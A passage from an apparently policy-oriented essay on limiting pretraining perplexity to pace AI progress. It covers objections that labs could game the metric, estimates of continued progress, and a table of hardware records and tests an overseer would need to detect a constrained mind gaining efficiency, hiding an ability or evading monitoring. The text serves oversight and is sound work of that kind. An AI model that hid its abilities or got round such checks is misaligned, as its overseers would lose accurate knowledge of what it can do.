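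| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a similar point using OpenAI's chart, which shows nearly the same loss for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he argues that changes in training can make the loss worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch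 such a crude trick, but subtler cases might be hard even to define as cheating.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies to track how able finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

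Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well each model's base model predicted new text. At a fixed perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar for code and ordinary web text. If it applies to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would also put more effort into everything the limit did not cover.

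Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, provided a third party enforces it. Their main worry besides gaming is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. Whoever broke the limit, or stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. An overseer who holds down a mind's test scores without restricting what it learns faces a similar risk.

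Perplexity is also a poor guide to efficiency, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Suppose again that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05). OpenAI's fall from 0.99 to 0.76 then corresponds to about 200 times as much effective compute if the minimum is zero, and about 320,000 times as much if the minimum is 0.5. An emulation has no pretraining stage, so the measure would hardly apply to it.

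### Combining records and tests

The table lists what an overseer would need in order to notice each kind of improvement.

| What happens | Hardware record or program check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mind does the same work with less computation | Signed count of operations, compared with finished work | Same score at a smaller budget |
| It uses the saving to think better | Count of operations, to confirm the budget | Higher score at the same budget |
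| It stores more results to look up | Memory and storage meter | Score with storage held at the approved size |
| Someone edits its learning rule or simulation software | Attestation of the parts that should stay fixed | New ability tests after any mismatch |
| It relies on outside help | Log of network connections | Scores with and without that help |
| It hides an ability | Record of the quality of its everyday work | Matched tasks under different descriptions |

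The overseer needs all of these, along with a reference curve for the approved version and a supply of unseen questions covering many skills. Without the count of operations, a higher score might only mean that the mind used more computation.

How often to test depends on how fast methods improve. If efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year, a fivefold gain takes more than three years, and one week of testing a year would probably be enough to detect it. If it rises 10-fold a year, the same gain takes about eight months, so a yearly test could come too late. The overseer would then have to test every few months, and whenever the hardware records showed retraining or an attestation check failed.
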